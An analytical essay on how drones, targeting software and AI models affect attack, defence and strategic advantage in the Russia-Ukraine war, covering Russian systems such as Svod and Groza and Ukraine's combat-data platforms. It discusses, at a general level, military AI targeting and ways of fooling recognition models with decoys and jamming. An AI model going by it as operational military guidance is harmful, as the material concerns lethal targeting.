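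The attackers then have to cross the kill zone, the strip on both sides of the front where drones find and hit much of what moves. Their chance of getting across falls as the zone widens. The table shows the share of soldiers who would arrive if drones hit a fixed proportion of them in each kilometre.

| Distance under observation | Drones hit 5% per kilometre | Drones hit 10% per kilometre |
|---|---|---|
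| 5 km | 77% | 59% |
| 10 km | 60% | 35% |
| 20 km | 36% | 12% |

Defenders also have to make dangerous journeys, because their food, ammunition and replacements come from the rear. Each defender who travels runs the same risk as an attacker, but fewer need to travel. If the risk is 10% per kilometre over 20 kilometres, an attacker who needs 100 soldiers at the far end must send about 820, while a defender who needs ten replacements must send about 82. So even when both armies improve their targeting equally, the one that must move more people loses more soldiers.

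Real armies avoid such odds by moving at night or in fog and by jamming the drones first. Kallenborn notes in *Swords and Shields*, an essay on autonomous weapons, that software which sorts intelligence helps defenders watch for an advance but also helps attackers find weak points. He thinks unreliable machines tend to favour the defender, who knows the ground and can prepare it to confuse them. But a government may start a war more readily if unmanned weapons reduce the casualties it expects.

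The Russian writers Pukhov and Baluyevsky similarly argue that nobody can now secretly move and concentrate forces for a main attack, and that armies must spread out so thinly that "the time of big battalions has passed". They add that long-range precision weapons let an army strike an enemy without manoeuvring within sight of him. That is true of destroying a howitzer, but troops still have to go to the village behind it to hold it.

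### What the map has done since 2022

By mid-2023 Ukraine had retaken about half of the land Russia had seized since the invasion, according to O'Brien's *The War That Defied Expectations*. It regained most of this in 2022, when Russia left the north and then lost ground around Kharkiv and Kherson. Ukraine's early use of drones for surveillance and strikes was key to the autumn advances, according to Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign-policy magazine. Better targeting has therefore helped an attacker in this war, though at a time when Russia had far fewer drones.

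Nothing on that scale has happened since. Ukraine's 2023 offensive in the south was meant to cut the land route to Crimea, but after five months The Economist put its advance at 17 kilometres. Russia then took hundreds of square kilometres a month through 2024 and 2025. Since May 2026 it has averaged about 10.5 square kilometres a month, according to the news agency AFP's analysis of ISW data, published in ta3's *Moskva hlási len minimálne územné zisky* (2026). Russia holds 19% of Ukraine, including what it took in 2014. Taking another 1% of the country would require about 20 months at 300 square kilometres a month, or 48 years at 10.5.

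Small net changes in territory can hide much larger advances by both sides. Russian troops entered 232 square kilometres in November, including places they had infiltrated without controlling, and Ukraine cleared about 214, according to the ISW figures in Dominican Republic Post's *Russia lost 68,000 soldiers in November to gain 20sq km of Ukraine* (2026), a republished Al Jazeera report. Russia's net gain was therefore about 18 square kilometres. Ukraine's estimate of 68,104 Russian casualties works out to about 3,800 per square kilometre of net gain, but about 290 per square kilometre entered. The second figure is the better guide to how many casualties Russia takes when it advances.

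Other counts differ from ISW's. Lenta.ru reported that Andrei Marochko, a retired officer from the Russian-backed forces in Luhansk, told TASS that Russia had taken about 300 square kilometres. Even if that count ignores everything Ukraine regained, it is nearly 30% above ISW's figure. Jomini of the West (2026), in *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, a newsletter that measures the front from Ukrainian military data, calculated that Russia had a net loss of ground for six weeks in a row. The disputed amounts are tiny compared with the changes of 2022, so the front is at a standstill whichever count is right.

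Improved detection is one reason better targeting has helped hold ground more than take it. The Russian army has largely replaced armoured attacks with infiltration by groups of two to four men, who creep past Ukrainian positions and look for drone and mortar crews behind them. The retired Ukrainian colonel Konstantin Mashovets told Al Jazeera that infiltration has become less effective because Ukrainian forces have got better at finding and killing infiltrators and Russia has fewer men to send. The infiltrators advance only where Russia can keep up an almost continuous flow of them. Mashovets did not say how much of the Ukrainian improvement comes from software.

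The standstill could also be temporary. Jomini of the West rates it "very likely" that Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas has culminated, meaning the attackers have run out of strength to continue. But in the last week of November, Russia gained 7.3 square kilometres towards Dobropillia and neighbouring Druzhkivka, more than twice its recent weekly average. The ground was also beginning to freeze, which makes it easier for vehicles to move.

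### The 2023 offensive

Ukraine had more American help preparing its 2023 offensive than for any earlier operation. Officers in Wiesbaden helped plan it and supplied coordinates throughout. The offensive was therefore a favourable test of whether good targeting is enough to break a defensive line.

Stephen Biddle, a Columbia University professor who studies why armies win battles, blames the failure mainly on Russia's defences. By late spring the Russians had built the kind of deep, prepared positions that attackers have struggled to break through for more than a century. His *How Russia Stopped Ukraine's Momentum* argues that a breakthrough usually needs a defender whose positions are shallow, badly prepared or poorly supplied, or whose soldiers do not want to fight. The Russians around Kyiv, Kharkiv and Kherson in 2022 fit that description, but those in the south in 2023 did not. Ukraine's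 access to American intelligence was broadly similar in both years, so it cannot explain the difference in results.

Better targeting helps an attacker less against deep defences, because each destroyed position has another behind it. Rockets can wreck a command post 60 kilometres back, but soldiers still have to clear the minefields under fire from Russian helicopters and artillery. Clearing a lane gives the defender hours or days to bring up reserves.

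Ukraine's choices also played a part. Entous reports that the Americans wanted the main effort to go south towards the city of Melitopol, but Zelensky backed a general who wanted to retake Bakhmut, so Ukraine divided its troops and shells. Everybody involved could see the same Russian positions, but they disagreed about which objective was worth the losses, which better targeting data could not settle.

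In *Prediction and Judgment*, a 2022 article in *International Security*, the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay explain why this sort of disagreement persists. They treat machine learning as an easier way to make predictions, which in their sense includes filling in missing information, such as whether a shape under a net is a gun. Easier prediction makes good data more valuable, along with judgment about which outcomes matter and what to risk for them. Both are often scarce in war, because the enemy hides and lies and commanders disagree about their aims. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect armies that adopt AI to become more complicated and more dependent on people, and expect enemies to attack the data and the judgment.

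Applied to Ukraine, their argument gives another reason why software helps defenders more. A defending brigade films the same few fields every day to see whether anyone has entered them, and nearly always wants to strike if someone has, so it has plenty of data and a simple judgment to make. An attacking brigade has few comparable cases to learn from when it guesses how many reserves wait behind a village it has never entered, and it must also judge whether taking the village is worth fifty casualties.

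The theory holds up fairly well, but Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote before armies used language models to propose plans. The US military has since used Anthropic's model Claude with Maven for targeting in Iran and Venezuela, according to Georgia Tech, where Lindsay teaches. Lindsay still holds that success in war usually depends on the people using the machines. Systems such as SPECTR and Marichka, which are meant to suggest courses of action, will test this more directly than recognition software has.

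### Cover and dispersal against a deeper kill zone

Biddle argues more broadly that new technology has changed the war in Ukraine gradually rather than radically. This builds on his 2004 book *Military Power*, where he argues that armies since 1918 have survived heavy fire by using cover, spreading out, and combining arms, so that artillery suppresses the enemy while infantry and tanks protect each other. In his view, an army that does this well suffers far less from a new weapon than one that does it badly, so skill explains battlefield results better than equipment does.

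Biddle (2023), in *Back In the Trenches*, applied this to Ukraine. He wrote that the tools are sometimes new but the results mostly are not, because each side soon adopts countermeasures that reduce the effect of the other's inventions. Tank losses were heavy, but they were also heavy in the great battles of the world wars. Some attacks broke through while others failed with the same weapons. In a summary for Military Times, Biddle argued that the war offered a weaker case than many assume for the abrupt changes to the US military sought by those who see a revolution.

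Soldiers' experience in 2026 still supports him on the value of cover, a principle soldiers already knew in 1918. In *Storm a treeline?*, a Ukrainian drone battalion trainer told Euromaidan Press that ten hits by first-person-view drones may achieve nothing against a strong shelter, whereas one sortie by a bomber drone carrying tens of kilograms of explosives does more. War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, reports that drone saturation has made concealment and dispersal decisive, and recommends tunnels, nets over roads and other overhead barriers to protect troops. In *Frontline Drones Doing the Infantry's Heavy Lifting*, an analyst told CEPA that Ukrainian assault teams sometimes sprint across open fields with almost no equipment, and that bomber drones bring their rucksacks once they reach the trees.

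The best reply to Biddle is that the kill zone has deepened since the period his 2023 evidence covers. At that time it was about five to ten kilometres deep, according to Open Forum's *Ukraine's drones take the fight to Russia*, and drones caused a small share of casualties, compared with more than 70% by 2025. Ukraine later set up five drone regiments and brigades to extend the zone 10 to 15 kilometres beyond the Russian front line, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026). CEPA estimates that it now extends 15 to 20 kilometres from the front.

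This extra depth hinders combined arms more than the other parts of Biddle's recipe. Men can still hide and spread out, but the vehicles, guns and fuel that must arrive together now come under attack long before they reach the infantry. Three men can still creep into a village this way, but they cannot hold it against a counterattack without support.

Ukraine's own line is also a difficult case for Biddle's argument. With perhaps 40 to 60 soldiers per kilometre, it looks like the thin defence that he says attackers can break. It has mostly held, probably because drones provide the depth that once came from reserves and second trench lines. Russia's defences in occupied Ukraine get their depth from drones as well as from reserves and successive trench lines.

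Biddle could answer that drones give a defence depth just as trenches do, and that attackers will learn to deal with them as they did with machine guns. There are signs that attackers are adapting. Ukraine gained local superiority in drones in part of the Dnipropetrovsk region in February 2026 and then pushed Russian troops back, according to Small Wars Journal. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025), a paper for the British defence institute RUSI, describes new ways in which Ukrainian units combine arms for an attack. The Hoover Institution, an American think tank, published an estimate that Ukrainian ground robots now carry out thousands of missions a month and cost about $24,000 each, so a brigade could buy 77 for the price of one armoured infantry vehicle. If a robot is destroyed while crossing exposed ground, the loss is also far less serious than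 that of a squad.

Some Western arms makers, including Armin Papperger, head of the German company Rheinmetall, think drones dominate only because Ukraine lacks better weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) published a reply noting that Iran's drones have caused trouble for American and Gulf forces, which have expensive weapons. This answers Papperger's argument, but it leaves open whether a strong air force could destroy the drone crews first and then let tanks through, because neither side in Ukraine has had an air force capable of trying.

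### Hiders and finders

In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), also in International Security, Antonio Calcara and four co-authors offered a more general reason to doubt that drones favour the attacker. They describe air warfare as a contest between hiders and finders. An aircraft has to find its target without showing itself to air defences, and an air-defence crew has to find the aircraft without revealing its own position, for example by switching on its radar. Drones face the same problem as other aircraft. They can also be slow, their radio links can be jammed, and they need support from other forces.

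A study of the fighting in western Libya in 2019 and 2020, the Syrian civil war, and the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan found that drones did not by themselves shift the advantage to the attacker, erase the gap between strong and weak states, or make close combat unnecessary. The armies in these wars mostly used small numbers of fairly large drones, so these wars are weak evidence about a front where each side buys hundreds of thousands of small drones a month. The finding about attackers has still held up in Ukraine, but the one about weak states has held up less well, since cheap drones have clearly helped a poorer country resist a richer one.

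Recognition software helps armies find targets, but AI can also help them hide. RAND's *Military Deception* (2019) suggested that AI might do more for deception than for detection, contrary to the hopes of American planners, who had wanted a complete view of the battlefield for decades. A dummy gun has to fool only the model the enemy is using now, but that model has to cope with any dummy that might be built. So far in Ukraine, detection has had the advantage over anything that moves in the open, while hiding underground has worked well.

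Other researchers at RAND, an American research organisation with close ties to the Pentagon, examined the wider question in a 2025 paper, *An AI Revolution in Military Affairs?*, and again in a 2026 report. Zachary Burdette and colleagues divide warfare into four competitions, which MIT Security Studies Program's *Burdette* lists as quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. AI may push each in a different direction, so an army could gain in one and lose in another. Burdette and colleagues call their assessment preliminary and say research on how AI will change fighting is at an early stage.

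Competition over numbers matters most to a smaller army. ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots* describes a scenario in which 950 cheap drones defeat a smaller number of better ones, according to equations like Lanchester's. A force of 100 drones would need each to be about 90 times as effective to match 950. If AI lets cheap machines do jobs that once needed trained crews, factory output becomes more important relative to the number of soldiers. This helps Ukraine offset its smaller population only while it can keep pace with Russian production. CEPA reported growing warnings that Ukrainian units lacked enough drones.

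Pukhov and Baluyevsky agree that the change is revolutionary but give AI a small part in it for now. They say the most important feature of the war's information network is the mass use of the internet through Starlink. They also write that computing power, more than territory or resources, will determine how strong countries are. That seems to conflict with giving AI a small part, unless they are describing later decades. They want Moscow to invest and warn that Russia will fall behind in computing within a few years, so they have a reason to make the stakes sound high. Their view that AI's present role is small is more credible because it doesn't help them argue for investment.

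### Deep strikes

An army that cannot advance may still try to make the war too expensive for its enemy to continue. Ukraine has greatly expanded its long-range drone attacks in 2026, using software such as PRISMA to plan them. George Barros of ISW told NPR that Ukraine can launch hundreds of long-range drones nearly every day (*Inside a secretive Ukrainian team launching deep drone strikes at Russia*, Michigan Public, 2026). According to the same report, crews who once needed half a day to set up a launch now fire at least ten drones in about two hours.

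Official totals are a poor measure of results. Zelensky, quoted in the report, said on 10 June that long-range drones had struck more than 356,000 Russian targets in a year. That would be about 975 hits a day, more than the number of long-range drones Ukraine launches on most days, and Russia intercepts most of those. The total is plausible only if it includes strikes by shorter-range drones near the front. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, put the damage to Russian military infrastructure at around $25.5 billion in April, according to Open Forum, but that figure depends on how his staff value what was damaged.

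Fuel market figures are better evidence because Ukraine doesn't compile them. Reuters counted 16 major refineries attacked between 30 October and 25 November. Its industry sources put Russian gasoline output at 2.5 million tonnes in November, down from 3.4 million in October, a 24% fall in average daily output, according to Meduza's *Russia's gasoline output fell by a quarter in November* (2026). By mid-November, refineries were processing 45% less crude oil than in late October.

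| Who gives the figure | What it measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters, 10 November | Refining capacity at plants that strikes had disrupted | About 30% |
| Reuters, 2 December | Fall in crude processing, late October to mid-November | 45% |
| Ukraine's military intelligence | Fall in refining output since January | 55.4% |

The figures measure different things, so they can all be right. Murdoch's (2026) Euromaidan Press article, *Reuters*, reports the Reuters estimate of 30%, which covers only nine refineries early in the campaign. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Tries to Keep Fuel Flowing* reports the intelligence agency's number and its claim that 15 of 38 key refineries had stopped. The agency carries out some of the strikes and has the most to gain from a high figure.

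Russia has made up much of the shortfall by importing about 500,000 tonnes of fuel, mostly gasoline, by sea and from Belarus. That would bring supply to nearly 3 million tonnes, while domestic demand in November usually stays below 3.1 million. Even so, the share of filling stations with gasoline fell from 90% on 10 November to 49% on 29 November, according to an app that collects drivers' reports. Drivers probably report more often where fuel is short, which would exaggerate the fall, but some regions can also run out while the national total looks adequate.

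The pressure lasts only while Ukraine hits plants faster than Russia repairs them. At 16 refineries in 27 days, or about four a week, 16 plants would be out of action at any time if repairs took four weeks, but only eight if they took two. After an earlier pause in the strikes, Russia rebuilt its stocks and claimed to have enough diesel to resume exports. Voloshin (2026), in *Hitting diesel*, expects a shortage this winter that will hurt freight companies and shops most. This economic damage reaches the front slowly, because a government at war can supply its army first.

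Recognition software and speed contribute little to these results, because refineries don't move and their positions are on public maps. Ukraine needed thousands of cheap drones with enough range, and routes around the air defences. The planning software may improve the routes, but the fuel shortage is mainly evidence of what mass production can do.

So far the strikes have not visibly changed Russia's aims. Putin acknowledged their rising economic cost in late November and promised retaliation, according to Jomini of the West, then signed a three-year budget that keeps national defence at about a third of federal spending. Russia has since stepped up its attacks on Ukrainian cities, with three daytime strikes in a row on Kyiv by 3 December, according to Bern (2026) in *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 3, 2026*. High oil prices have helped Moscow bear the cost. UNITED24 Media's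 *Ukraine Hits Russian Refineries Nine Times in 13 Days* describes the strikes as blunting a windfall from oil above $100 a barrel. ISW sees a more modest purpose in some of the attacks, which is that hitting air bases and factories can reduce the number of bombs and missiles Ukraine's scarce interceptors have to stop, as reported by Katola (2026) in *Ukraine is hitting Russian oil, petrochemicals, and strike bases*.

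### Making up for smaller numbers

Russia's losses now exceed its recruitment. The economist Janis Kluge, cited by Smart and Pfarrer, estimates that the army signed up some 263,000 people from January to September 2026, or 29,000 a month. Ukraine's General Staff puts Russian losses for the year so far at 449,404, or about 41,000 a month, according to h.ua's *У листопаді 2026 року Росія втратила рекордні 68 104 військових* (2026). On these figures, the Russian army keeps its size only if at least 29% of the casualties return to duty, or 57% at November's rate of 68,104.

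Western governments estimate that nearly 70,000 Russian troops were killed or seriously wounded in November, close to Ukraine's figure. The match is weaker evidence if both estimates relied on the same Ukrainian drone videos. An official quoted in i24NEWS's *Nearly 70,000 Russian troops killed or seriously wounded in November* (2026) said that replacing losses at this rate would require a wider mobilisation. Putin has avoided one since 2022, and 57% of Russians told the Levada Center in October that they feared a general mobilisation. Ordering one could replace Russia's losses for a while but would hurt him politically. Otherwise, the army will probably have to attack less.

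These figures support half of the premise. By Lanchester's model, Ukraine would have to inflict two casualties for every one it suffers to match an army twice as large. It publishes no comparable monthly count of its own losses, so nobody outside the two governments can check whether it does. But Ukraine has held a very long front against a larger army despite being short of infantry, and Russia's gains have fallen from hundreds of square kilometres a month to almost none. Drones did most of the killing. Shared maps and live video let a few crews cover ground that once needed whole battalions. Recognition software probably helped them notice infiltrators sooner, though how much it contributed is unknown.

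The same tools have done much less to recover territory. Ukraine says its ten-month operation "Кит" ("Whale") freed 875 square kilometres and 37 settlements, according to h.ua. That is a success for an outnumbered army, but at that pace Ukraine would need more than a century to recover everything Russia holds.

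## Whether a lead can last

For most of the war Ukraine has had better shared maps and artillery software than Russia. That advantage shifts the balance of power only if Russia can neither copy the tools soon nor find ways around them, or if Ukraine keeps improving them faster than Russia catches up.

### From one grand system to small tools

The Russian military tried for about two decades to connect its sensors, headquarters and weapons in a single automated command system, much like the American CJADC2. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, a study by Kateryna Bondar, traces the effort to the early 2000s. The defence ministry began with standards for terms, equipment and data. In 2013 it adopted Astra Linux, a Russian operating system, to reduce its dependence on Microsoft Windows. The part for front-line units appeared at the Kavkaz 2016 exercise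 and went into production by 2018. Field reports described unreliable data links and poor resistance to jamming.

Bondar blames organisation more than technology. The state institutes that did the work had specialised in missiles and radars, and they developed software slowly. They gathered requirements partly through paper questionnaires, and many offices shared responsibility for the answers, so programmers often started without knowing what soldiers needed.

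Russian troops found their own substitutes, marking targets in AlpineQuest, a map app for hikers, and streaming drone video over Discord, a chat service for gamers. In early 2025 somebody circulated a copy of AlpineQuest that secretly sent out users' locations, contacts and files. Russia had banned Discord in 2024, but many units kept using it through connections that disguise their traffic, because they had nothing as good.

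### Glaz and Groza

Volunteers and civilian engineers wrote better replacements. Glaz ("eye") and Groza ("thunderstorm") date from 2023, and their developer is still unknown. Pilot versions reached units in early 2024, and by August 2025 drone, artillery and mortar crews were using them routinely, according to CSIS.

Suppose a Russian drone pilot sees a Ukrainian howitzer in a tree line, puts the crosshair on it and clicks. Glaz, a program on the drone's remote control, works out the howitzer's coordinates from the drone's flight data and sends them to a teammate's tablet, where another program, Groza, marks the gun on a map. Groza then calculates range, direction and barrel angle from stored firing tables, and an officer passes the result to a battery. When the first shell lands, the pilot moves the crosshair to the crater and Groza calculates the correction.

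Marking the crater also cancels part of the program's error. If the drone hovers at 300 metres and sees the howitzer 30 degrees below the horizon, the gun is 520 metres away along the ground. If the program takes that angle to be one degree too small, it places the gun about 22 metres too far away. But it also places a shell that lands 100 metres beyond the gun too far away, by a similar amount, so it measures the gap between them as about 107 metres and the correction is wrong by only 7 metres.

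Groza now also lets units reserve radio frequencies, because Russian drone crews had been jamming one another. A companion program, ZOV Maps, replaces AlpineQuest. Groza and ZOV Maps together do much of what Kropyva and Delta's Mission Control do for Ukrainians. None of the steps above needs a trained model.

CSIS reports that the software cut the time from detection to impact from hours to a few minutes, but doesn't explain how the times were measured. The "hours" may describe an unusually slow day. Ukrainian gunners also report times of a few minutes, so Russian crews with the software are probably about as fast on this task. Russia's artillery academy in St Petersburg teaches the software, and a drone school called Arkhangel teaches it in a ten-day programme. Bondar finds that Russia is often slower to invent such tools but quick to standardise and teach whatever works.

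### Svod in late 2026

Svod is the defence ministry's own shared map and the closest Russian counterpart to Delta. In August 2025 the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, said it would be tested that autumn and then extended to every force grouping, the government newspaper Российская газета reported in July 2026. He later set September 2026 as the deadline for extending it to all six groupings that fight in Ukraine.

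On 24 November 2026 his deputy, Dmitry Shcherbinin, told the newspaper Коммерсантъ that the ministry had met the deadline, because all six groupings had used Svod's services to some extent in September. That would be true even if only one battalion in each grouping had tried the map. In its headline on the same interview, the state agency РИА Новости wrote that the groupings had tested the system. Shcherbinin said the next steps were to add users and train instructors, which suggests that many troops still lack it.

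He describes Svod as a set of connected services that show the electronic, air and engineering situation and let neighbouring units pass targets to each other. Both ordinary soldiers and commanders can use it. According to TASS's *Svod system data can be used to train military AIs*, Belousov has promised access from platoon level upwards, on approved devices, with weather reports and satellite images.

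Shcherbinin insists that Svod is not an automated command system, but its trial now includes more than a map. According to the state news site Вести, General Konstantin Nechaev, who commands the "Centre" grouping, reported in July that an automated strike system now ran within Svod. "Automated" could mean anything from sending coordinates to a gun to choosing the gun. Nechaev also said that every unit using Svod praised it, but he was speaking to the minister who had ordered it.

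More ambitious software is still in trials. Коммерсантъ reports that Shcherbinin described AI that combines sensor data, open sources and satellite images, identifies objects and the links between them, and recommends targets. It can also suggest weapons based on speed, range, accuracy and cost. He said Palantir and Anduril, an American arms company, make comparable products, and that part of the Russian work was undergoing combat trials. The Russian design resembles Maven's, but he gave no results, so outsiders cannot tell whether its advice is any good.

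### Models anyone can download

Russia can adapt open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, instead of training large models from scratch. According to CSIS's summary, Russian developers adapt such models for military use and run them on closed local computers. CSIS lists the language models Mistral from France, Qwen from China and LLaMA from the United States, as well as YOLO, a family of models for finding objects in images.

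The detailed evidence on language models is weaker than the summary suggests. Bondar studied civilian job advertisements that ask for experience with these models and concluded that the military would probably use the same tools. She repeats the finding in her later paper on Russian drones. The inference is reasonable, since export controls on chips do not stop anybody from downloading a model, but it is not based on observing soldiers use the models.

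Russian military writers rate their country's AI as much readier for some tasks than for others. On a nine-step readiness scale, where 1 means that researchers have established a basic principle and 9 that a system has proved itself in real operation, they give image and signal recognition 6 to 9 and text analysis only 1 to 3. Developers of image recognition had plentiful footage and could test their systems quickly in combat. A state research centre also gives defence companies a free toolkit, Platform-GNS, for training recognition models and running them on Russian processors.

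Weak text analysis matters because commanders spend over 55% of their planning time preparing documents, according to an estimate CSIS cites. The weak rating is already somewhat out of date. More than 2,000 people in over 35 central military bodies now have access to a language model on the Russian defence ministry's confidential network, according to Коммерсантъ's *Доступ к языковой модели Минобороны получили более 2 тыс. человек* (2026). The model searches and summarises laws and drafts short notes. The ministry plans to add its own orders and field manuals.

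Finding a regulation is much easier than planning an attack, and Marichka, the Ukrainian army's planning assistant, still runs on test data without access to real orders, so Ukraine's lead in this area looks small. Where both armies can download similar models, an advantage has to come from other resources, such as labelled footage, trained users and a working connection.

The Russian ministry also wants to develop its most important software itself, instead of handing all new projects to the defence industry as it used to, Коммерсантъ's *Минобороны займется критичными для армии IT-разработками* (2026) reports. The plan covers ten years, with the main steps due soon. If it works, it would remove the obstacle that Bondar thinks made the earlier system fail.

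### Hiding from the model or cutting the link

Russia can also reduce Ukraine's advantage without matching it. Countermeasures can stop software from recognising a target or keep information from reaching the people who need it.

| Countermeasure | What it defeats | Usual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Infiltration by two to four men | Recognition | Lower flights, infrared cameras, more drones |
| Dummies, nets and repainted vehicles | Recognition | New footage, a second type of sensor |
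| Jamming | Communication, and satellite positioning | Cable-guided drones, terminal guidance |
| Strikes on command posts | Communication, and the officers who decide | Small, scattered posts and distant servers |
| Blocked satellite terminals | Communication | Radio and fibre-optic cable |
| Spyware and break-ins | Secrecy, and trust in the map | Approved apps and devices |

Small groups are hard to recognise partly because they take up so little of the image. If a camera image 1,920 pixels wide covers a strip of ground 200 metres across, each metre gets about 10 pixels. A seven-metre lorry is about 67 pixels long, but a man seen from above, perhaps half a metre across, is only about five pixels wide. To show him as large as the lorry, the drone would have to film a strip one fourteenth as wide and make 14 times as many passes over the same field. Movement and body heat make men easier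 to detect, which is one reason infiltration has become less effective this year.

Jamming cuts off the recognition model's video but leaves the model intact. It also hurts the army that does it, as Russian drone crews found before Groza let them divide up frequencies. A strike on a command post kills experienced people, but another post can open the same map because Delta's servers are elsewhere. Hacking the map can do more lasting harm than either, because soldiers who suspect that the enemy can read it may stop entering their positions on it. Shcherbinin told Kommersant that Ukraine already uses groups of AI agents in cyber operations against Russian systems, and gave this as a reason to improve Svod's security.

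Decoys and jamming are most effective together. Suppose a drone's recognition software flags ten howitzers, five of them dummies, and a pilot watching the video rejects four of the dummies. The crew then wastes one attack in six. If jamming cuts the video before he can check, and the drone attacks whatever the software flags, the crew wastes five in ten. Better terminal guidance solves the communication problem but relies more heavily on recognition.

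Each side can usually repair the damage, but the speed varies. The Russians can repaint a lorry in an afternoon, while developers need examples of the new disguise before they can retrain a model to recognise it. Zvook's team needs about a week of recordings to recognise a new type of drone by its sound. Recovering from the loss of a satellite network has taken Russia much longer. In June, ISW still thought it was failing to adapt to February's Starlink cut-off.

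### What the Dataroom holds

Ukraine's best hope of staying ahead is to improve its technology faster than Russia can copy it, and its government expects combat data to make that possible. Brave1, the state's defence technology cluster, opened its Dataroom with Palantir in January 2026, using the military's records of Russian aerial threats. Gosselin-Malo reports that the Dataroom's first priority was the Shahed, a long-range attack drone. Ukraine wants its interceptor drones to find and hit Shaheds with little human help, because Russia sends too many for pilots to handle one by one.

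Only Ukrainian companies could take part at the launch. By late November over 130 companies had developed more than 1,000 models there, according to defence ministry figures reported in Компьютерное Обозрение's *Платформи Brave1 Dataroom та Avengers Labs об'єднають для створення AI-моделей*.

In May the ministry counted more than 100 companies and over 80 models. Since then the number of companies has grown by about a third and the number of models at least tenfold, so the later model count probably includes every version of each model. Neither count shows how many interceptors in combat use these models, or how much more often those interceptors hit their targets.

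The ministry now plans to merge the Dataroom with Avengers Labs, whose 5 million labelled frames mostly come from Delta. A government resolution of March 2026 sets the conditions for joining Avengers Labs, and more foreign partners are due to join the merged platform under agreements between governments.

The public announcements of Ukraine's arrangement with Palantir do not specify data rights or commercial terms, as EconoTimes' *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data Through Palantir Software* points out. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Palantir may use what it learns from the arrangement for other customers, who owns a model that a company trains on the platform, or what Ukraine pays.

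### Whether sharing gives the lead away

In August 2026, Britain became the first foreign state to sign up for Avengers Labs. The British government called the platform a "goldmine of battlefield data" (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). Ukraine removes identifying details and releases footage only after a delay (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*).

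Denmark followed on 18 November. Its defence AI centre can train models on the platform and use them in its own weapons, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI* (2026). Partners cannot download the footage, but they can take away models trained on it. A Danish company could then use such a model to label its own footage and train another model.

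The partner gets a snapshot, so it has to come back for fresh examples when Russia fields a new vehicle or a new kind of netting. Sharing on these terms spreads Ukraine's present ability among its allies while keeping them dependent on its future data. It doesn't weaken Ukraine against Russia, and Ukraine may get something in return, since Britain has asked its companies for technology that works when communications or satellite navigation fail.

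Russia can find weaknesses in models trained on the closed platform without ever seeing the training footage. *Компьютерное Обозрение* is therefore too confident when it describes the platform as letting foreigners train models without risk of a leak. The models have to run on drones, and some drones land in Russian hands nearly intact. Engineers who recover a model can test dummies and paint against it until they find something it misses. The more companies field models trained on the same frames, the more chances Russia has to find a weakness they share.

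Such material is also available outside the ministry's platforms. Hale (2026) reports in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* that the American company Enabled Intelligence plans to train drone software on 500,000 hours of footage from the war. Much of that footage may show empty fields, and people or software must label it before anyone can train a recognition model on it in the usual way.

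### Russia films the same war

Ukraine's data is most likely to give it a lasting advantage over states that are not fighting. An army at peace can buy tanks and hire programmers, but it cannot film thousands of real attacks under jamming against crews who are trying to hide, or learn within days whether a new model works. This is why Denmark and Britain want access to the data.

Russia has all of those things. It needs images of Ukrainian vehicles, and its drones film them every day. In mid-2025 Belousov ordered a database of Ukrainian losses to drones. A ministry video that August showed software collecting pilots' reports, with each pilot's footage linked to a personal number. The stored material is also used to train AI. According to TASS, Shcherbinin said in November 2026 that Svod also stores everything it receives and produces, and that this material can be used to train military models.

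A Russian colonel quoted by CSIS said Russia was striking roughly 300 targets a day. If each strike yielded 50 usable frames, a year would produce about 5.5 million, more than Ukraine's labelled collection. People would still have to label them, and the work of labelling held Avengers back until volunteers and companies helped.

The quality of the records could be a bigger problem. CSIS's paper says the personal numbers rule out manipulated results, but a number that identifies who filmed a strike doesn't show whether the target was a dummy or already a wreck. In July 2026 Belousov told developers to make Svod's assessment of drone crews more accurate, which suggests that the records still had errors.

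Extra data also helps less and less. Suppose a recognition model's error rate falls with the fourth root of the number of training frames, a plausible rate for such systems. A side with five times as many frames would then make about a third fewer errors, say 13 in 100 instead of 20. New disguises could erase that advantage if the larger collection is older. Recent footage is more useful than a big archive, and both armies get new footage every day.

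Ukraine is no longer the only side getting fast feedback from its soldiers. Shcherbinin describes support centres in each Russian grouping that take complaints about Svod by phone or chatbot. Developers then fix the fault and send everybody the update. Delta's developers have long worked this way, and Ukrainian crews have had years to get used to asking for changes. Russian officers are unlikely to report faults as freely to a ministry that wants good news, given what General Nechaev told his minister.

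### How long the leads have lasted

The dates allow a rough measurement of Ukraine's lead in three tools.

| Tool | Ukraine | Russia | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery program | The army starts distributing ArtOS, 2014 | Pilot versions of Glaz and Groza reach units, early 2024 | About ten years, or two since the full-scale invasion |
| Shared map | The government approves Delta, February 2023 | All six groupings use Svod to some extent, September 2026 | Three years and seven months |
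| Labelled drone footage | Volunteers start Avengers, 2022 | Belousov orders a database, mid-2025 | About three years |

The gaps are between different kinds of milestones, since Ukrainian units used Delta before the government approved it, and Svod is still only partly in use. In early 2025, Russian military scholars gave a shorter estimate, that Russia was 1.5 to 2 years behind in software for managing drones. They may have wanted to alarm their superiors into spending more. By their estimate, Russia would reach Ukraine's early 2025 level between mid-2026 and early 2027, which fits Svod's timetable well. But Ukraine has also advanced, and Delta now handles about twice as many video streams a month as it did in 2025.

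Advantages that depend on a particular weapon or connection have lasted much less time. Russia's Rubicon units began steering attack drones by Starlink in late 2025 and lost the ability in early February 2026. Ukraine's satellite-guided strikes were doing well this autumn until speed limits cut them back on 14 October. Russia has had other leads, including the cable-guided drones that helped it in Kursk in early 2025 and possibly the self-targeting V2U.

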